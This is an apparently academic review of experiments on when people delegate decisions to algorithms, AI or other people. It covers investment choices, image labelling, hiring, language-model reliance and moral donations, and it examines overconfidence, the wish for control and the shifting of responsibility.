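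Clients who made better investment decisions themselves delegated less, as the decision rule predicts for people with a high p. Clients delegated more if they trusted the kind of delegate on offer or were inclined to shift blame onto others. A person who wants someone to blame may have a negative c, because she gains by not deciding herself.

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2024), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, looked for this motive in people's choices. Almost 600 online participants could pay to copy the choice of an earlier participant, called an expert. In the simplest task, one option paid 100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and the other did the reverse, so an expert could do no better than guess. The fee was 10 pence for some participants and 1 pound for others, or about 1.5 and 15 per cent of average earnings. A surprisingly large fraction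 still delegated, even when they could not see the experts' past earnings.

Freer and colleagues see this as evidence of blame-shifting, or more broadly of a wish to avoid making decisions. Some participants may have been confused, since those who could not see earnings still saw ratings of the experts' quality and may have thought that good experts were better at predicting coin tosses. The result still fits the sizeable minority in Freundt and colleagues' experiment who would pay not to choose. Because no algorithm was on offer, the result provides no evidence about d, but it is a reason not to treat every act of delegation as a sign of confidence in the delegate.

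### Pricing the refusal

A yes-or-no choice shows the sign of a preference but not its size, which is what the menu of payments in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's 2024 experiment adds. A participant's switching point is the lowest payment at which she gives up the decision, and under the decision rule it is just above

(p − q)V + c + d.

If the menu includes negative payments, which make giving up control cost more than keeping it, it can also identify people who would pay to use the algorithm.

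A single menu gives only this total. A second menu with a human delegate would have a switching point just above (p − h)V + c. Subtracting the second switching point from the first leaves (h − q)V + d, which equals d when the participant believes the two delegates are equally accurate.

In their 2025 follow-up, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf asked each participant about both an AI agent and a human agent, and found that people underused both but preferred the AI. Because the same person answered both questions, her overconfidence and general desire for control affected both answers and cannot explain the difference. On average, then, participants either liked the AI better or expected more of it. People who answer both questions may also try to look consistent, which would make the gap smaller than if different people had answered each.

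The reluctance to delegate to both people and algorithms is the more important part of the result, because an aversion to algorithms cannot explain why people also underuse a human who outperforms them. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022), a study of delegation to autonomous AI, also starts from a problem that is older than the technology. Delegating means giving up power and therefore control, and earlier research had found that people delegate too little.

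### Three weeks of trading in Pisa

All of these experiments are short, and most participants first encounter the algorithm during the session. Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, instead had people trade on an artificial stock market for three weeks, on their own phones or computers. The 409 participants who completed the experiment, mostly students at the University of Pisa, could buy or sell three fictitious stocks every eight hours. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, and then chose how to trade in the third. About half had the algorithm first. At the end, the researchers paid each participant the value of their portfolio in one randomly chosen week.

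Each stock was in a good or a bad state, as in Mannheim, but had only an 80 per cent chance of keeping that state from one round to the next. A rising price was therefore a reason to hold a stock and a falling one a reason to sell. Many investors do the opposite, selling winners and keeping losers, which economists call the disposition effect. One version of the algorithm traded optimally, and the other, less useful version blocked all trades. Each version took over in every second round, and about half the participants could override its decisions.

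Only 36.7 per cent adopted the algorithm for the third week.

| | Algorithm used in week 1 | Algorithm used in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks trades, no override | 37.5% | 19.0% |
| Blocks trades, override allowed | 43.1% | 31.6% |
| Trades optimally, no override | 37.8% | 41.2% |
| Trades optimally, override allowed | 37.8% | 50.0% |

What people learn about an algorithm's quality may fade within a week if they stop using it, an effect that an hour in a laboratory could not show. Participants who had just spent a week with the algorithm were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt the optimal version than the blocking one. Among those who had traded alone since using it, the difference had disappeared.

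Gaudeul and Giannetti also conclude that people prefer an algorithm they can override. The percentages support this, but less strongly than the paper's significance levels suggest. Among participants who had used the algorithm most recently, the right to override raised adoption by about 10 percentage points, but a direct comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The evidence that overrides worsened trading is clearer. On a scale where optimal trading scores 1 and its exact opposite scores −1, participants who had the optimal algorithm in the first week scored 0.55 if they could not override it and 0.32 if they could. Those trading alone scored 0.02.

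Even three weeks were too short for participants to see how good the algorithm was. Its optimal version was right 54.8 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for never trading. A week contained only 63 price changes across the three stocks, so chance alone would typically move a success rate by about 6 points in either direction. Like the Mannheim investors, participants reacted to luck. Among the quarter least successful on their own, 46 per cent adopted the algorithm, compared with 31 per cent of the most successful quarter.

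When asked for their main reason, 40 per cent of those who refused the algorithm said they liked to keep control, 25 per cent that it reduced their performance and 18 per cent that they had fun trading. These answers are suggestive, but the list of reasons did not include a dislike of leaving the task to a machine, so anyone who felt that way had to choose control or "other reasons". The experiment also had no option to delegate to a person, which could have shown whether participants objected to the algorithm or to delegating at all.

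### What each design can exclude

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannheim | A human fund manager | Control and overconfidence as reasons for choosing one delegate over the other | Whether investors wanted to delegate at all |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | Own decision, with human professionals for comparison | General reluctance as the reason for differences between delegates | Beliefs about delegates' skill and motives |
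| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024 | Own decision, at varying payments | Missing performance information as the only reason for underuse | Control, overconfidence and dislike of algorithms |
| Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025 | Own decision, with a human agent for comparison | Dislike of algorithms as the main reason for underuse | Control or overconfidence |
| Gaudeul and Giannetti | Own trading | Lack of any experience with the algorithm | Control, overconfidence and dislike of algorithms |

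Together, the experiments that compare delegating to an algorithm with delegating to a person give little evidence of a general dislike of algorithms in investment and similar paid tasks. People who must delegate are roughly indifferent between a competent person and a program, or lean towards the program. They are reluctant to delegate when they could decide for themselves. It is harder to say how much of this reluctance comes from love of control and how much from overconfidence.

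### A mistake or a taste

The answer affects whether anyone should try to change these choices. A refusal is a mistake if the participant would reverse it once she knew her own success rate and the algorithm's. By that test, the Pisa participants who refused the optimal algorithm because they thought it reduced their performance were mostly mistaken, and so were those who kept trading alone after a lucky week. Someone who refused because she enjoyed trading was not mistaken, as she gave up a small amount of money to do something she liked.

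Like enjoyment, a wish for control is at least partly a preference rather than a mistake. Most participants in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues were willing to pay for a choice that brought them no practical benefit, which a false belief about skill cannot explain. Irlenbusch adds that resistance to AI may express a principled concern for agency or dignity, which a payoff comparison would wrongly count as an error.

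This defence works only if people know roughly how much money they give up to keep control, and the Pisa participants had no good way of finding out. People must also bear the loss themselves. Participants who kept the decision did so in all these experiments, but a pension trustee with the same preference would keep control at the pensioners' expense.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that efforts to increase the use of algorithms should address concerns about control as well as trust. That is sound advice if the goal is more use. But if an investor knows how much she loses by deciding for herself and is content to lose it, persuading her to delegate would raise her earnings without necessarily making her better off.

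## Knowing when the algorithm is better: image classification and hiring

The Mannheim investors chose a delegate for six decisions at a time, so they only needed to know which delegate was better on average. A person who can delegate each case separately can gain more, but she has to know which cases the delegate would handle better. Suppose a program reads X-rays more accurately than a doctor overall, but the doctor does better with certain fractures. She would get more accurate results by reading the X-rays of those fractures herself and delegating the rest than by delegating all of them or none.

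In the decision rule, p and q now differ from case to case. The doctor may know little about q, but she can get a long way with self-knowledge alone, by keeping the cases she would get right and delegating the ones she would get wrong. Delegating a case that she would get wrong cannot lower her accuracy, however bad the program is. If she sorted the cases perfectly, her combined accuracy would be

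p + (1 − p)r,

where r is the program's success rate on the cases that she gets wrong. Even a program that is less accurate than she is overall can help her, as long as it gets some of those cases right.

### Sharing 100 images with a classifier

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a 2019 working paper, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how well people sort cases in this way. They published an extended version in 2022. The experiment used 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large database of labelled images. For each photograph, participants from Mechanical Turk saw ten possible labels, only one of them correct, with 13 example pictures per label. They earned 50 cents for taking part and 5 cents for each correct label. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that labelled 77 of the photographs correctly.

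The researchers randomly assigned 449 participants to three groups. One group labelled all the images alone. Another could press a button to delegate any image to the AI. These participants knew how accurate the AI was but did not see its answers. They earned 5 cents for each correct label, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

The third group also labelled every image, and the researchers later used its answers to simulate delegation from the classifier to people. The classifier gives each label a score, which serves as an estimate of the chance that the label is right. If its highest score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the participant's answer counted. Otherwise, the classifier's answer counted.

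| Who decided | Images labelled correctly | Shortfall from the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 71.7% | 18.2 points |
| Participants, with the option to delegate | 74.0% | 15.9 points |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 12.9 points |
| AI, with the option to delegate | 87.0% | 2.9 points |
| Best possible allocation | 89.9% | |

The best possible allocation counts an image as correct whenever either the participant or the AI labelled it correctly. It implies that r was 64 per cent, somewhat below the AI's overall 77 per cent, so the images that people mislabelled were also harder for the classifier. This allocation would still have raised participants' accuracy by 18 points. Their actual gain was about 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they would have earned more by delegating every image without looking at it.

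The classifier's simple rule gained 10 of the 13 points available to it. Combined accuracy would have fallen below 77 per cent with only three of the 146 participants in the third group. The rule also worked when both the classifier and people saw low-resolution images. The classifier alone was then right 54 per cent of the time and people alone 48 per cent, while the best version of the rule reached about 63 per cent.

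The classifier is old, and its accuracy is now only of historical interest, but people's poor judgment about which images to give it is still relevant. This kind of self-knowledge matters less as programs improve, though, because nobody needs to know where they are weaker than a program that is almost always right.

### Unwilling to delegate or unable to judge

Participants may have delegated badly because they did not want to use the AI, because they had no good rule for when to use it, or because they could not tell which images they would get wrong. Fügener and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a second experiment with 453 participants, who rated how certain they were about each image on a scale from 1 to 4. In one group, participants chose which images to delegate. The researchers advised participants in another group to delegate every image they rated below 4. In the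 last group, the computer automatically delegated any image they rated below 4.

| Delegation | Images delegated | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Free choice, with advice | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Participants who received the advice delegated as much as those who had no choice, which suggests that they were willing to use the AI once they had a rule. Although delegation more than doubled, accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The gain from automatic delegation was barely statistically significant, and the gain from advice was not significant. If unwillingness had been the main obstacle, taking away the choice should have brought accuracy much closer to 90 per cent.

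The certainty ratings indicate what went wrong. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70 per cent of people working alone had labelled correctly, participants were more certain the easier the image was. On the 41 harder images, their certainty hardly varied with difficulty. Delegation in the first experiment followed the same pattern. Participants delegated about 18 per cent of the images that 70 per cent of people got right and about 2 per cent of those that everyone got right, but the share they delegated was roughly the same across the harder images, regardless of difficulty.

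Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", meaning knowledge of what they know. This conclusion is somewhat too strong. Averages for each image can hide a participant who is good at dog breeds and knows it. Participants' certainty ratings were also related to whether their individual answers were right. In the free-choice group, participants' own answers were right 43, 52, 68 and 87 per cent of the time at the four levels of certainty.

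The biggest problem was that participants made errors when they were fully certain. The group with automatic delegation gave the top certainty rating to about two-thirds of the images. If 13 per cent of those answers were wrong, as in the free-choice group, participants kept about 9 wrong answers in every 100 images, and no rule based on their own certainty could have prevented this.

There is also more evidence of reluctance to delegate than the paper's conclusion suggests. On the harder images, the group with automatic delegation reported being about 0.4 points more certain than the free-choice group. The researchers suspect that some participants exaggerated their certainty to stop the computer from delegating their images. Participants could not delegate to a human, so the experiments cannot rule out a dislike of algorithms.

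The results of a further experiment in 2021 are harder to explain by poor sorting. Half of its 289 participants saw the correct label after each image, along with their own answer and the AI's. They delegated 12.4 per cent of images, almost the same as the 12.0 per cent delegated by participants without this feedback. The median participant in each group delegated one image out of 100. Accuracy was only 54 per cent with feedback and 53 per cent without it, which the researchers attribute to careless work during the pandemic. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so delegating every image would have raised accuracy by more than 20 points.

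Someone who is right about half the time can benefit from an AI that is right three-quarters of the time if she knows that it is better overall, even if she doesn't know which images are hard. These participants may have overestimated their own ability, wanted to make the decisions themselves, or been too inattentive to think about it.

### Hiring with a formula

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, studied the simpler problem of knowing one's overall success rate. Their online experiment had 744 participants acting as workers and 754 as managers. Workers had two minutes to solve up to 12 visual logic puzzles and another two minutes to count the zeros in up to 12 grids of numbers. They then did a "job task" of seven puzzles and five grids. They earned 15 pence for each correct answer in one randomly chosen task.

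Each manager saw the complete results of 20 workers and then made 20 hiring decisions, each between two workers. She knew the two workers' gender and their scores in the first two tasks but not in the job task. She earned 2 pounds if, in one randomly chosen pair, she had hired the worker with the better job score. She then estimated how many of her hires were correct and chose whether her own decisions or an algorithm's would determine this payment.

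The algorithm predicted each worker's job score and hired the worker with the higher prediction:

predicted job score = 2.6 + 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × grids − 0.35 if the worker is male.

The algorithm subtracted points from men because women in the experiment did better in the job task than men with the same earlier scores. For example, a woman who scored 4 on puzzles and 6 on grids has a predicted score of 6.26, while a man who scored 5 and 6 has 6.24, so the algorithm would hire the woman. It picked the better worker in 66.9 per cent of pairs, compared with 55.9 per cent for the managers. Delegating was therefore worth about 22 pence on average, but nobody told the managers how accurate the algorithm was.

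| What managers learned before choosing | Delegated to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Only what data the algorithm used and what it aimed to predict | 34.1% |
| The algorithm's formula as well | 32.2% |
| How many of their own hires were correct | 49.8% |

Managers in the last group also learned whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. This feedback raised delegation by nearly 16 percentage points. It also raised the share of managers who chose the better option, given their own record, from 35 to 53 per cent.

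### Whether overconfidence is enough

Dargnies and colleagues attribute the managers' reluctance to overconfidence. In the hiring experiment, managers who overestimated themselves more were less likely to delegate when they received no feedback. An advice-taking experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), also supports this explanation. People who overestimated their competence tended to discount AI recommendations that they should have accepted.

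But the managers were barely overconfident on average. They believed that 11.5 of their 20 hires were correct, when 11.2 actually were. Men overestimated themselves by about 0.7 hires and women hardly at all. The average error of 0.3 hires is 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the algorithm's 11-point lead.

The researchers' own regression suggests that feedback did more than correct overconfidence. Feedback raised delegation by about 13 percentage points even among managers whose estimates had been exactly right. Each hire by which a manager had overestimated herself added about 3.4 points to this effect. The implied effect is 30 points for a manager who had overestimated herself by five hires and about zero for one who had underestimated herself by four. At the average overestimate, overconfidence accounts for only about 1 point of the effect.

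It isn't obvious why feedback would influence a manager who had already guessed her score correctly. She may have been unsure of her guess and hoped that she had done better. Seeing a score of 11 out of 20 may have made it harder to ignore that she was wrong almost half the time. Or she may have taken the feedback as a hint to delegate, because it arrived just before the choice. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

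Half the managers still kept their own decisions after learning their scores. They may have valued control or thought the algorithm was no better than they were. The researchers did not ask managers how accurate they expected the algorithm to be, so q in the decision rule is unknown. Managers had also finished all 20 hiring decisions before they chose whether to delegate, so delegating meant throwing that work away.

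Feedback therefore had a large effect in the hiring experiment and none in the image experiment. The pandemic-era participants' lack of care may explain some of this difference, but the hiring feedback was also easier to use. A manager delegated all her decisions or none, so a single total gave her much of the information she needed. A participant labelling images saw individual results and had to work out from them both her overall accuracy and the kinds of image she tended to get wrong. The German students who forecast share prices did delegate more over time, and they could see what they would have earned by always delegating.

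Overconfidence alone does not explain the results of either experiment. In the image experiments, even a participant who knew her overall success rate would have delegated poorly if she could not tell which of her answers were wrong. In the hiring experiment, most managers judged themselves fairly accurately on average and still refused an algorithm they knew little about.

### Gender and the workers' choice

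Workers in the same experiment chose whether a manager or the algorithm would pick between them and another worker, and they received a 50 pence bonus if hired. Because the decision was about them, their motives differed from the managers'. Workers who thought they had done well compared with others were more likely to choose the algorithm, whereas managers who thought highly of their own hiring were less likely to. Confidence makes people favour whichever procedure they expect to reward their ability, whether or not it is an algorithm.

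The share of workers who chose the algorithm was 46.7 per cent when it used gender and 59.1 per cent when it ignored gender and workers knew this. The effect was similar for men and women, which fits a general dislike of decisions based on gender. Self-interest also mattered, because workers were more likely to choose the algorithm if they thought it favoured their own gender more than managers did.

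Workers were often wrong about this. On average, they expected both managers and the algorithm to hire slightly more men than women. The researchers created pairs of candidates, many of which matched a man with a woman who had similar scores. In these pairs, the algorithm hired women 85 per cent of the time and managers 56 per cent. Women were the better candidates in 63 per cent of cases, so the algorithm, though more accurate than managers, favoured women more than their results justified.

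People who make hiring decisions in real firms may have similar concerns. *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023) describes a study in which about 400 managers and executives evaluated algorithms for a firm between 2019 and 2022. Most of the algorithms would have improved performance considerably, but participants were unlikely to recommend them, and their recommendations depended strongly on how the algorithm affected the number of women hired. A manager who rejects a more accurate algorithm because of that effect may still have judged her own ability correctly.

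### When an explanation helps

In Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, showing managers the formula did not make them more willing to delegate. Delegation was 2 percentage points lower among managers who saw it. With about 250 managers in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely. The result for workers is less certain. Their acceptance of the algorithm was 46.7 per cent without disclosure and 50.6 per cent with it, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 13 points.

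The formula shows how the algorithm weighs puzzles, grids and gender, but not how often it picks the better worker, so a manager could understand every term and still not know whether to expect 55 or 67 per cent accuracy. Irlenbusch argues that more information helps people to rely on AI appropriately only if it lets them do something useful, such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Dargnies and colleagues add that the formula may have looked too simple to be good, or that some participants may have found it hard to understand.

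An explanation can still change how people delegate if they learn something about themselves from it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) reports two incentivised experiments with professionals. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment listing prices. In the other, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction or receiving feedback on their own.

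Before starting, half the participants saw graphs showing how each feature of an apartment or a loan affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. These participants became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. The effect appeared mainly when the AI's logic differed from the participant's. For example, a loan officer who has paid little attention to whether an applicant is a new client may see that the AI gives this a lot of weight and begin to doubt her judgement of new clients.

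This may explain why the hiring formula had no such effect. Estate agents have their own views about what makes an apartment expensive, and an explanation can contradict those views. The hiring managers had learned about the workers from 20 examples a few minutes earlier and probably had few firm views to revise. They also had to delegate every decision or none, so they could not act on any new doubts case by case.

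Von Zahn and colleagues found that such explanations can also lower people's confidence even when they perform well. If a professional disagrees with the AI because she has information that the AI lacks, an explanation may persuade her to delegate cases that she would handle better herself.

### Language models and changing tasks

An image classifier does one job, and a user can learn roughly how often it fails. A language model may correct grammar, plan a journey and answer questions about a picture in a single conversation. Its error rate differs between these tasks, so the user has to estimate q separately for each one.

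*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this problem, in which 240 participants worked on the same three tasks. On each trial, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. The AI was simulated, with prewritten outputs and a fixed accuracy for each task, so the researchers could compare participants' beliefs with those of an ideal learner.

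Participants carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If they ended a task believing that the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they began the next one expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational, because a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, since a system that is bad at grammar may well be bad at planning journeys too, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had set the accuracies separately.

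The evidence that people learned too slowly is more convincing. Suppose a participant expects the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 cases right. If it then gets only 5 of the next 10 right, she should lower her estimate to 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which here would leave her estimate at about 72.5 per cent. Someone who learns so slowly will rely too much on a model in tasks it does badly and too little in tasks it does well.

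Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy influenced their choices more than their confidence in their own ability did, which is another reason to doubt that overconfidence is the main cause of poor delegation in every setting. The paper is inconsistent on whether self-confidence mattered once beliefs about the AI were held fixed. According to the abstract, it still reduced reliance, but according to the introduction, it did not predict delegation.

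Since the outputs were prewritten, the experiment cannot show how people respond to a real language model's mistakes, which may come in fluent and confident prose. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* argues that people may mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding the subject, and so think more highly of themselves as well as of the AI. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a language model's answers made people more confident in their own, especially when they also saw how confident the model was.

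The other solution in the image experiment was to let the classifier decide which cases to pass to a person. This worked because its scores were accurate, implying an average success rate of 76.9 per cent when the actual rate was 77. Language models' estimates of their own performance may be less accurate. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models can decide when to pass a question to a teammate and found only a limited ability to judge their own knowledge.

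*Nudgeability* (2026) examined models that could answer a question or delegate it to a tool. The researchers inserted short statements of confidence or doubt into the models' written reasoning, and the models delegated according to these statements rather than their actual competence. Even a neutral sentence, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, reduced one model's delegation by 31 percentage points on one set of questions, although the typical effect across models and tasks was close to zero. An organisation that let such a model choose which cases to send to its staff could not count on the gains the old classifier achieved.

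## Delegating moral choices, and how others judge the delegator

In most of the experiments so far, participants delegated decisions about their own pay. Many real decisions affect someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lender's applicant. The decision rule still applies if V is the value a participant places on a good outcome for that person. But the participant may also want to delegate to avoid responsibility for the result, which lowers c. Other people may also treat the participant differently for having delegated.

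### Two results that seem to conflict

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, studied whether people would let a machine do a task that affected a third party. Participants hesitated to delegate to it, and impartial observers judged such delegations critically. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor participants' trust in it explained this, and a survey after the experiment did not support other explanations. Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may have an aversion to machines in moral matters as such.

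In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found that people preferred the machine. Participants chose between donating $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The first donation went ahead unless the participant switched to the second within 20 seconds. This design borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to intervene to save more people. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

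Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the choice to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Those who delegated would not learn which donation was made. The instructions did not explain how the AI or the other participant decided.

| Participants | Decision | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
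| 800, mostly students in Karlsruhe | Which charity receives a donation | 4.5% | 17.7% |
| | Which of two donation vouchers to destroy | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| About 4,840 in Germany and the US | Real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| | Hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

The larger samples were representative of their countries by age and gender, so the result does not depend on students at a technical university. A follow-up with 592 Americans tested whether participants had avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden him. Assuring them that he had already made his choice made little difference. With this assurance, 11.6 per cent delegated to him, compared with 11.0 per cent without it, while 18.6 per cent delegated to the AI.

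### Why the results might differ

The findings conflict partly because studies compare the AI with different alternatives. Even with a real donation at stake and an AI available, 70 per cent of Hüholt and Szech's representative samples and more than 80 per cent of their students decided for themselves. A researcher who had offered only the AI could fairly have concluded that participants were hesitant to delegate to a machine, but the comparison with a human delegate shows that they were even more hesitant to delegate to a person.

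Real stakes do not explain why the two experiments differ, because third parties stood to gain or lose money in both. Within Hüholt and Szech's second study, however, the AI's lead over the human delegate was 5 percentage points when the donation was hypothetical and 14 points when it was real. Surveys about imaginary dilemmas may therefore understate how readily people use a machine when they face a real choice.

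Between the experiments, ChatGPT was released and everyday contact with AI became much more common. Hüholt and Szech accept that this may have led people to trust AI's moral judgement more than an ordinary person's. No one has run the same experiment in both periods, so how much attitudes have changed is unknown.

An experiment from early 2019 suggests that the difference in dates is not the whole explanation. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), two of whom had also run the 2018 experiment, let 149 participants at a German university delegate a task that determined someone else's pay. Of those who could delegate to a machine, 56 per cent did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person. The margin of error on the difference is about 16 points either way, so there may have been no preference for the machine, but a strong aversion to it is unlikely.

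The kind of task may matter more than when the experiments were run. In 2019, the researchers programmed the machine to do as well as the human participants, and showed each participant the error record of the kind of delegate she could use. Participants also worked on visual puzzles, whereas the published version of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes the earlier task as purely mathematical. Someone who delegates a calculation when mistakes would harm someone else risks picking an incompetent delegate, a risk donors did not face because the donation choice had no correct answer. This risk could make people more cautious about delegating, but none of these experiments varied the kind of task while keeping everything else the same.

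### Relief from responsibility

Responsibility shifting means delegating in order to feel, or appear, less responsible for the outcome. Earlier experiments showed that people do this with human delegates, and Hüholt and Szech propose that AI makes it easier. Unlike people who use a machine to cheat for money, their participants gained no money from either donation, so delegating could only benefit them psychologically or save them effort.

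The students' stated reasons offer little direct support for this. In the first study, 68 of 400 students delegated to the AI, and 27 of another 400 delegated to another participant. Thirty of the 68 wrote that the AI would make a better decision, but only one of the 27 wrote this about the other participant. Almost the same number wanted to hand over responsibility in each group, 13 with the AI and 12 with the other participant. By their own account, then, the additional delegators mostly chose the AI because they thought it would decide better.

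They had no evidence for this belief. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the answers of participants who made the donation choice themselves, so it imitated much the same people as those who served as human delegates. Students in the soldier experiments similarly expected a program to make far fewer errors than a person.

Hüholt and Szech argue that believing AI chooses better may itself be a way of shifting responsibility. A participant who would rather not choose between two groups of children can persuade herself that the AI would choose better, and then delegate with a clear conscience. This is a form of "moral wiggle room", in which people use uncertainty to justify what they already wanted to do. If so, people should think more highly of AI when they face a real choice and can delegate it to an AI.

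To test this, the researchers asked everyone in the second study to rate, from 1 to 5, AI's ability to make such decisions.

| Delegate on offer | Rating of AI, hypothetical donation | Rating of AI, real donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Another participant | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the increase of 0.18 points is small, and participants gave the ratings after deciding whether to delegate. A more innocent explanation is that participants with a real donation at stake learned that a university was letting an AI decide how to spend real money, which is some evidence that the AI was competent.

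When participants could delegate a real donation to the AI, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of feelings such as compassion and guilt, but no more capable of thinking or planning. This counts against the explanation that they rated AI more highly just because a university was willing to use it, since that willingness would more naturally suggest that an AI can think than that it can feel.

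Responsibility shifting explains the results for the human delegate less well. If people delegate to escape a burden, they should delegate more when the burden is real, whether a person or an AI takes it over. With real stakes, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent, but delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 per cent. This fall, which Hüholt and Szech had not predicted, accounts for more than half of the increase in the gap between the two. They suggest that people may feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is another human. Students in the soldier experiments gave a similar reason, that they felt obliged to earn their own reward, more often when their aid was human.

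Delegators also reported feeling less responsible than people who decided for themselves. On a five-point scale, the difference was about three-quarters of a point when the delegate was human and one point when it was the AI. People who felt less responsible to begin with may have been readier to delegate, so this difference does not show that delegating made them feel less responsible.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such advantage for machines. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one side divides money and the recipient has no say. Two people made the decision jointly, or one person made it with a machine. The type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty participants felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what they chose. But these participants still shared in the decision,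 and a machine might offer more relief to someone who can delegate the decision entirely.

### How the affected person judges the delegator

A delegator may also hope that others will blame her less. A four-stage experiment by Feier and colleagues in 2019 measured blame by letting people change the delegator's pay.

1. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten puzzles, choosing the pattern that completed a sequence.
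2. Participants then learned whether their possible delegate was another participant or an algorithm, and saw how many errors such delegates made. Each chose whether her own answers or the delegate's would count. The computer drew one of the ten puzzles, and a third participant received extra money if the answer that counted was correct.
3. Each participant judged the person whose decision affected her own pay. She could raise or lower that person's pay by up to 4 euros.
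4. Participants guessed how many errors they had made, with 5 euros for a correct guess, and chose between lotteries that measured their attitude to risk.

In the third stage, participants entered an amount for each of four cases before learning what the other person had done or whether it had worked. The amount for the case that had occurred took effect. Every participant therefore judged failed delegation, even if the other person had succeeded or had not delegated.

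| Average change to the other person's pay | When the possible delegate was human | When it was a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Own work, success | +€2.03 | +€2.38 |
| Delegated, success | +€2.09 | +€2.70 |
| Own work, failure | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| Delegated, failure | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

On average, participants rewarded the other person even after a failure, so blame here means a smaller reward. People who delegated to a machine that failed received 44 cents more than people who failed by themselves, a difference that was barely statistically significant. When the failed delegate was human, the difference was 10 cents and not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

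The experiment is too small to show whether delegating to a machine reduces the penalty for failure more than delegating to a person does. The reduction was about 35 cents larger with a machine, but the margin of error, calculated from the reported tests, is roughly 50 cents either way. The significant result is for machine delegation compared with a person's own work. That result is one of four such tests, and its p-value of 0.041 would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

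If machines do offer protection from blame, the delegators did not seem to use it. Their choices depended mainly on how well they thought they had done themselves. Each additional error a participant believed she had made raised her odds of delegating by about half, whichever delegate she had. Someone who wanted the third participant to be paid would behave this way.

The lenient judgements in 2019 also contrast with the observers' criticism in 2018. The observers were impartial, whereas the judges had their own money at stake and had seen how often the machine made errors. The judges knew that the delegator had seen this too, which makes it harder to call her careless. Delegating to a machine with an unknown or poor record might protect her much less from blame.

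### When delegating costs goodwill

In the puzzle experiment, the machine worked on behalf of the person who judged the delegator, and the delegator gained nothing if it failed. Delegating to a machine is most likely to reduce blame in cases like this, where an honest attempt to help goes wrong. It is more likely to reduce goodwill toward the delegator when the delegator wants something from the other person, such as repayment of a loan or a larger share of a sum of money.

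*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), published by Netspar, a Dutch research network on pensions, used a modified trust game in which one participant can lend money to another, who is free not to repay it. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm than when it was a person. These differences appeared even though the study kept the financial incentives and what participants could observe the same. Borrowers explained their behavior by saying that the lender had made little effort and was not really involved.

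When a lender considers a borrower and decides to trust her, the loan is a kind of favour, and people tend to return favours. The borrower may feel she owes much less to a lender who left the decision to a program.

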